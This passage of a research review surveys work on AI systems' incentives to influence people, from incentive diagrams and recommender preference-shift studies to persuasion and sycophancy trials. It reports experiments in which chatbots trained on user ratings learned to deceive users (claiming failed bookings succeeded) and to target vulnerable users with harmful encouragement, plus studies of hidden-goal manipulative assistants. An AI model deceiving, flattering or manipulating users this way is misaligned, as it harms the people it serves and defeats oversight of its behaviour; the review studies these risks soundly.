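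A designer can look for such incentives before training anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a causal influence diagram, which is a causal diagram with special nodes for the system's decision and its reward. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable $X$ if controlling $X$ is a means of getting reward. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there must be some decision $d$ such that

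$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa]$$

Here $U$ is the reward and $pa$ is what the system observes before it decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the reward if the system follows its policy but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. Suppose a recommender does best by showing political posts, which the user clicks 7 times in 10. If the user's opinions were what they would have been after seeing apolitical posts, the user would click the same political posts only 5 times in 10. The two expectations differ, so the recommender has an incentive to control the user's opinions. The difference is Pearl's indirect effect from the corridor example, with the optimal policy as the reference action.

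A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so a recommender rewarded for clicks can have an incentive to change opinions. The opinions the user already held before seeing the posts also affect clicks, but the recommender can't change them, so it has no instrumental control incentive over them.

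A chatbot trained on users' ratings has a similar diagram. Its reply affects how well the user thinks it did, which affects the rating, which supplies the reward. The user's belief and the rating both lie on this path from reply to reward, so the chatbot can have an incentive to control either. Another path, the one the designer wants, runs from the reply to the help the user actually gets, and then to the rating.

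Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't compare the strength of different incentives. A path shows only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create an incentive. Without a path there is no incentive, but the system can still influence people. For example, if a recommender's reward came from a fixed model of what the original user would click, the path through changed opinions would disappear, but its posts could still change opinions as a side effect. An incentive also differs from an intention, because it concerns what an optimal policy would gain from control, whereas *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the reasons for which an agent chose its policy.

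### Which taste should count?

The diagram can show that a system would gain by changing someone's taste, but not whether it should. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take up that question. In the office-supplies example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's preference $\theta$ was fixed. Here it can change, and the AI's action $a_t$ can affect how:

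$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The reward becomes $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so the same event can score differently under different values of $\theta$. Here $\theta$ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Including $\theta$ in the state, as in the models described earlier, would let a planner compute an optimal policy, but someone would still have to decide which value of $\theta$ to use when scoring each step.

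Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide. The table applies them to the viewer, assuming that scores are never negative, that the viewer's taste would not change without the service, and that leaving it alone counts as doing nothing.

| Notion of alignment | What scores each period | Viewer's taste | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The taste the person has at that moment | Shifts it (31 against 24) | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
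| Final reward | The taste the person ends up with | Shifts it (at least 27 against 24) | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The taste the person started with | Leaves it (24 against 7) | Can hold people to tastes they would outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | The tastes they would have had without the system | Leaves it | Gives up on helping people develop better tastes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The taste at that moment, but the system may not alter how tastes develop | Leaves it | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
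| Myopic reward | The present taste, counting one period only | Leaves it (6 against 4) | Misses later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One taste that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to decide which taste is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every taste the person could come to have | Leaves it | Doing nothing may be the only option |

ParetoUD requires a policy to be "unambiguously desirable", meaning at least as good as inaction under every taste the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy can improve on under one taste without doing worse under another. Shifting the viewer's taste fails because it scores only 7 under the old taste, less than inaction scores.

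Five of the eight notions favor leaving the viewer's taste alone, which seems right in this example but may not in another with the same numbers. A piano teacher might assign Bach to a student. The first piece scores 4, the student comes to love Bach, and the later pieces score 9 by the new taste and 1 by the old. A rule against changing the viewer's taste would also stop the teacher from assigning Bach. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the influence in their own examples can seem desirable when a different story is given for the same mathematics.

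Scoring by the person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but anyone who becomes one comes to dislike that life. By Derek's initial preferences, an AI assistant should keep encouraging the ambition. This encouragement changes what Derek wants. He becomes a poet, no longer wants to be one, and scores each period at −10.

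Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and made up, so they prove that each notion can fail, not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues also assume the designer knows the person's possible preferences and how those preferences change. Real designers don't know this, so the problem is harder in practice.

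### Short-sighted training can still reward influence

The myopic row of the table suggests a simple fix, rewarding the system for the current period only. Leaving the viewer's taste alone earns more reward over one period (6 versus 4), but shifting it earns more over two (13 versus 12), and the lead grows with every further period. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a person who can switch once, irreversibly, between two sets of preferences. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, causing the switch becomes optimal over a long enough horizon.

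But some influence has an immediate benefit and does its damage later. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes users trust the recommendations less, so a recommender that optimizes only for immediate results will choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. No single horizon therefore removes every incentive to influence people.

It is also hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their results by changing the people or data they will encounter next. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though it weren't there, and "revealed" if training would lead a capable enough system to act on it.

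In one test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperated would average 0 a round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defected. The training rewarded only the current round, so the agent should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

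Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that had happened to cooperate started the next round better off, so it was more likely to score well and be copied. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. A standard method called Q-learning also produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs, without any copying between agents.

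They next built a toy news recommender that learned to predict which article a user would click. Showing users an article raised their interest in similar ones, and how much the top article interested them affected how often they came back. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. Over 20 runs, accuracy improved faster with population-based training than without it. Users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically all one type of user.

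Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so it isn't evidence about real readers, but the simulation is useful for comparing the two training methods, which had the same measure of success. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Tests on a weak recommender may therefore be a poor guide to how a stronger one would affect its users.

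### Recommenders and tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured something close to the viewer's two totals. They simulated users whose tastes moved towards whatever they expected to enjoy most, given what the recommender had shown them. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. One recommender learned to maximise engagement over the long run, and another learned to maximise it only for the next choice.

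The long-run recommender got 7.49 in total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, and the short-sighted one got 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by the users' initial tastes, the long-run recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one got 1.99. They also scored the choices by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. By that measure, the long-run recommender got −1.09 and the short-sighted one got 2.01. The long-run recommender had made users' tastes cluster in one region. The short-sighted one, which considered only the next choice, did the same to a lesser degree.

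These figures show that the incentive can be strong enough for a standard learning method to find, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose a setting where a recommender would gain by shifting tastes. When they penalised departures from the two comparison tastes, long-run engagement fell to 5.28 and the score judged by initial tastes rose to 6.21.

An experiment on X supports part of this account. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, views on current policy issues changed but self-reported partisanship did not. After the algorithm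 was switched off, users kept following accounts they had found through it. That may help explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects.

The X experiment supports an arrow in the causal diagram from the feed to people's opinions. The algorithm has an incentive to change those opinions only if there is also an arrow from the changed opinions to engagement. The experiment doesn't establish that changing people's views increased engagement, since livelier posts alone could explain the rise.

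### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when it is trained on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

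They chose four situations in which they expected trouble. In the first, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In the second, users asked for advice about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug, when they were unsure about it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of these users went ahead. In the third, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, and in the fourth, to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

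Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so in the therapy-like conversations the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and to give suitable advice to nearly everyone else.

Even a small group of users is enough for training to reward treating them differently. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 only of sound advice. A model gets 980 good ratings if it gives everyone sound advice, 20 if it gives everyone encouragement, and all 1,000 if it can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of. The size of the majority protects the minority only if the model can't distinguish them. In the main experiment, the gameable users' background information included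 hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a version without those hints, the model still singled them out using other cues.

An average over all users could easily miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. The pattern of harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

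The model's written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and they caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

These experiments are good evidence that ratings can reward influence, but weaker evidence that they can reward changing what people want. The user in the therapy conversations already wants to do the harmful thing, and the user with the failed booking ends up with a false belief. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Exploratory runs of up to ten steps didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. It is therefore still unclear whether a chatbot would learn to change a user's values over months.

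### What happened with real users

Developers have since trained models on real users' reactions, with milder results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test in a live chat service where users could leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The test compared an ordinary model with two trained to earn more of these reactions, one moderately and one aggressively. Each model answered at least a million prompts. Those two received more Love reactions than the ordinary model. Mostly their personalities changed, though the aggressively trained model also began ending conversations unnecessarily.

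That partly confirms Williams and colleagues, since training on approval did produce a behaviour nobody wanted. The report doesn't describe any targeting of vulnerable users. But the researchers looked for changes by reading responses, so they might have missed a model that behaved badly with one user in 50.

A larger case came in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI said that several changes may have combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that these changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Doing so could expose flattery that users later tire of, but it could also reward slower influence, as in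 the taste example, where the shift increases reward only when later periods count.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility varied with how the model framed its message, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Being gameable may therefore be less a trait of 2% of users than a state that many people are in some of the time. If so, a model would need to recognise when people are susceptible rather than which people are. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study of 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so a strategy that wins approval from simulated users may have less effect on real ones.

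### Preferences made in interaction

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on psychology and behavioural economics to argue that preferences are layered, change over time and take shape through interaction. The layers run from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The paper rejects the assumption made so far, that a person already has a taste which the AI then satisfies or changes. Even asking someone what they want can help to form the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate.

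If so, no assistant can avoid affecting preferences, and the question becomes which effects to allow. Their model follows the state of the world $x$, the person's preferences $\theta$ and the person's beliefs $b$:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

The new term, $m$, represents how the product presents information and options. Separating it from the AI's action $a$ helps show whether a change in the person comes from what the AI learned or from what its designers built around it.

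The system should improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while meeting five constraints. It should not set the layers of a person's preferences against each other. The person should be able to endorse the result at the end. The system should limit how much it changes preferences and should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

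The limit on influence compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{max}$$

where $d$ measures distance. If the viewer's old taste is 0 and the new one is 1, shifting it gives distances of 0, 1, 1 and 1, so a total budget $B$ below 3 would forbid it. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{max}$ as a limit on the speed of change. As written, though, it limits how far preferences may be from the baseline, however slowly they got there. The averages matter too. If a designer took them over all users, a chatbot that moved 2% of people from 0 to 1 would register a distance of only 0.02.

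The other constraints don't settle the viewer's case. The viewer ends up pleased with the new taste, so testing for endorsement at the end has the same weakness as final reward, and the shift need not involve any factual error. The answer depends almost entirely on the baseline, as it did for the courteous car. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings and that a human tutor may suit education. A human tutor might well have changed the piano student's taste too, so an AI teacher that did the same would use little of its budget.

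They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their own framework avoids that by letting someone choose the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance. They acknowledge that limiting change can be wrong when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and that the framework doesn't determine which changes are improvements. They don't propose a way to measure the layers in a real person, and they report no experiment.

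Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she is asking for now, but if it complies, her original request was pointless. If it has meanwhile eased her worries about her health because doing so earned better ratings, it is also partly responsible for the later request. A friend would have no formula for resolving this either, but Carroll and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that people still manage to help each other in ways they find acceptable.

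## What trials show about beliefs, intentions and actions

An incentive to change people matters much more if AI systems can change them. Researchers have now tested whether they can, in studies with tens of thousands of people. Some studies asked people what they believed after talking to an AI, others asked what they intended to do, and a few recorded whether people gave up money or signed something.

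Changing people's beliefs doesn't always change what they do. Suppose people rate their support for a new law from 0 to 100, and a conversation with an AI raises each rating by 13 points. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 still opposes the law and won't sign a petition for it, while someone who moves from 80 to 93 might have signed anyway. The conversation changes behaviour only for people who were already close to signing. A chatbot may also change behaviour without changing beliefs, for example when a supporter who never got round to signing does so because the chatbot asked.

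Intentions also do not always lead to action. It is easy to tell a researcher that you will apologise to your sister, but apologising means remembering to do it, finding the right moment and putting up with some embarrassment. Settled plans, in Bratman's sense, tend to last until the time comes to act, but an answer to a survey question may not express a settled plan.

### Stated beliefs

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their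 agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The researchers compared the AI models with skilled human persuaders. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers were professionals who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Compared with the control group, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9. The AI models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

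Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Forty-three of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

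Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what they heard was false. Persuasion is supposed to offer reasons that a person can check and reject, but these people apparently couldn't check much in the time they had.

Most of the effect faded over the following months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that in an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the change remained after a month. In the later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Small lasting effects might add up in people who use chatbots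 every day, but this experiment didn't test repeated conversations on the same subject.

### Stated intentions

A chatbot can also influence what people plan to do in their own lives, often by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattering advice affects people in a quarrel. They first found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

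Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. Flattery reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28% and 21% in the imagined dilemmas, and by 10% in the real conflicts. Even within the third experiment, flattery affected intention less than belief. People rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, but their willingness to make amends fell by only half a point.

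Nobody checked whether the participants later apologised. Everyone in the experiments also got either flattering or unflattering advice, and in the imagined dilemmas the unflattering advice was that they were in the wrong. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. A group that got no advice would have helped to separate the two effects.

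The effect was about the same whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human, and whether its tone was warm or mechanical, so changing either was not a remedy. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality. The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how they might see it, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologise.

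Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied assistants that work against the user. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or a habit of self-blame. People rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One assistant tried to help, one had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same kind of hidden aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

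In the financial decisions, 62.3% of choices shifted towards a harmful option with the secretly hostile assistant, compared with 35.8% with the helpful one. The paper's results section instead gives 61.4% and 28.3%, so the exact gap is uncertain. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The list of strategies did not increase the shifts, which were 59.6% and 41.5% with it. Most people still found the hostile assistants helpful. Participants had nothing to lose by following the advice, however, and people spending their own money might have checked whether the product existed.

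### Whether manipulative tactics help

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the study of 10,101 people mentioned earlier, also tested whether manipulative tactics make an AI more effective. In nine experiments across the UK, the US and India, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer people's views on a public policy or on a choice between two investment funds or two health supplements. Two versions of the AI had a hidden goal. One had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other had instructions not to deceive people or invent information. A third group of participants read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to an AI. The researchers call influence manipulative if it deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason, which is one of several competing definitions.

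Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The two versions did about equally well at changing people's beliefs and getting them to say they would sign a petition, with no detectable gain from the added manipulation. Both did better than the cards.

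The pattern varied across trials. In the financial trials, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already held, and in the health trials it was better at getting people to switch supplements. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear whether different tactics explain those results.

Some tactics may also have backfired. People were less likely to move the AI's way in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. A model might use guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective whatever its actual effect. Both versions could also make ordinary arguments, and if the number of claims matters as much as it did against the debaters, those arguments may have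 caused most of the effect.

The same trial found only a loose connection between belief and action. After the conversations, people could commit some of their bonus payment. In finance, those who had talked to either version of the AI were more likely than the card readers to commit money to their chosen investment. In public policy, the AI changed more minds than the cards did, but it didn't significantly increase donations to a group campaigning on the issue. Participants in India were more likely than others to commit money in the policy and health trials, even though the conversations and cards had strengthened fewer of their beliefs.

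### Real actions

In Akbulut's trial, the campaign groups and supplements were fictitious, though participants didn't know that. The UK AI Security Institute's other 2026 study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues), used real petitions. AI models talked to 14,779 UK adults, each about one of eight petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation.

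Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about 8 pence. In a dull task where each click raised more money, they made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

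The conversations that changed the most minds were not the ones that got the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and found almost no correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing ($r = 0.05$). The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, with a similar result ($r = 0.18$). These figures are only weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With 15 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

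The separate results for each strategy show more clearly that changing people's opinions differs from getting them to act. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the least effective way to get them to sign the petition, adding 16.2 points. Getting them to plan when and how they would act, which psychologists call forming implementation intentions, added 21.2, and a mixture of every strategy added 23.7. Opinions also moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A campaign that wants signatures may therefore do better to prompt its supporters than to convince its opponents, and a study that measures only opinions would miss most of what the campaign achieved.

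In the fourth experiment of the debater study, Claude Opus 4.6 competed at soliciting donations with eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a conversation lasting a median of ten minutes, each person decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1, and neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

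A trial published in November 2026 did not find this. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. About 150 of the 572 participants acted as advisers, so roughly 420 decided how much to give.

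People thought the AI was more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, and it wrote about eight times as many words. Yet people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without any advice, and none of the differences was significant. The evidence that AI advice has no effect is weak, because the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. But the trial was large enough to rule out a big increase. The results are compatible with AI advice lowering the average donation by up to about £10 or raising it by up to about £1. An effect as large as the one for Save the Children, 21% of the sum available, would have raised it by about £20.

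### Why the results conflict

The two donation trials gave the AI different instructions. One told Claude to raise money for Save the Children. The other explained the lottery to ChatGPT and told it to stay on topic, but didn't tell it which choice to encourage. When ChatGPT was asked for its own answer outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90. It adjusted to the person it was talking to and endorsed what they were inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, so its advice was unlikely to change what they gave.

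If we put the trials that measured giving side by side, the effect falls as the AI's instructions move away from the donation itself.

| Trial | What the AI was trying to do | Compared with | Effect on giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Save the Children | Get a donation | A neutral chat | 21.3 points more of the bonus |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Get a signature | A neutral chat | 4.9 points more of the bonus |
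| Akbulut and colleagues, public policy | Change a view on a policy | One-sided cards | No significant difference |
| Maier and colleagues, lottery | Give advice, with no set aim | No advice | 4.7 points less of the prize, not significant |

The trials differ in other ways too, so the table can't prove that the instructions explain the pattern. People may find it easier to give away some of a £1 bonus than half of a £97 prize, though a prize they probably won't win may also be easy to give away. Maier's participants wrote down a provisional amount before they got any advice, and many may have stuck to it. Akbulut's card readers had already seen arguments for one side, so any extra effect of the AI is harder to detect than it would be in a comparison with a neutral chat.

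Differences in design may also explain why reviews find no overall advantage for AI. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found that AI was about as persuasive as humans. It covered all kinds of AI communicators, including virtual assistants and robot journalists, and most of that work predates current language models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only language models. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, combined 12 comparisons from eight studies and found an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

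Results vary a lot between the studies behind that average, and some of the variation probably comes from how each contest was set up. Asking a human and an AI to write one message of similar length removes the AI's advantage in speed and most of the extra claims it would otherwise make. When Hackenburg and colleagues imposed similar limits in conversation, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The format also matters. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message it had written. An average of zero across older and more restricted comparisons is therefore compatible with a clear lead for newer models in long text chats.

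### Persuasion outside paid studies

Almost everyone in these trials was paid to talk to the AI, and a campaign usually can't expect strangers to give it 14 minutes. Suppose a campaign sends a chatbot to 100,000 people and 2% of them stay for a full conversation. If the petition result held for those 2,000, the campaign would gain about 390 signatures, compared with 19,700 if everyone took part. Doubling the number who stay would help as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness. The people who stay may well already support the cause, which would make them easier to get to sign but also more likely to have signed without being asked.

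Hackenburg and colleagues raise this problem in both of their 2026 papers. They point out that messages generally differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, and that platforms can keep automated accounts away from their users. Their participants had also volunteered for online studies, and people who avoid such studies may react differently. These are good reasons to expect much smaller effects from an AI that has to find its own audience.

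But many people go to a chatbot for advice, so it already has their attention. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They used language models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them, and looked for signs that a person might end up with false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments, or act against their own values. They call these reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion.

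| Kind of distortion | Severe risk | Moderate or severe cases analysed | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% of conversations | 7,200 | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgment | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 7,883 | None found |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 13,172 | 0.018% of conversations |

The risk depended heavily on the subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The risk was also higher when the person was in distress or treated the AI as an authority.

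In the cases where the AI seems to have affected people, some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and, as a result, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it and that it hadn't sounded like them. The AI often agreed with something the person already suspected, and the person built on that. It rarely made up the false belief itself.

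Rates this low are hard to measure. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%, about the same as the figure for confirmed false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings, and over 95% of its labels were within one step on a four-step scale, but one step can separate a mild case from a moderate one. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice often never return to say so. The study also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether, for example, someone who confronted colleagues they believed were spying on them would have done so without Claude's help.

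Even a very low rate can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved as Claude did, about 76,000 of those conversations would carry a severe risk of false beliefs.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average for every kind of distortion. The share was also above average where people seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. It was well below average where people had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs, and these people often expressed regret. The share of risky conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't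 tell whether this was because the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

These ratings are consistent with the flattery experiments, in which people preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. They don't show that training on ratings must make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented conversations designed to prompt an AI to take over someone's judgment. When they used the model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, it selected replies that took over the person's judgment about as often as random selection would have.

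## How AI assistants shape the judgment of people who use them

When an analyst asks an AI agent to clean a dataset and fit a model, the work involves many choices with more than one reasonable answer, and the agent tends to favor particular answers. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand over such work still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how often the answer the agent favors becomes the expert's decision.

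### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

The 50 participants worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy changes. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. The board required a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Participants spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

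Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list of decisions they faced, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
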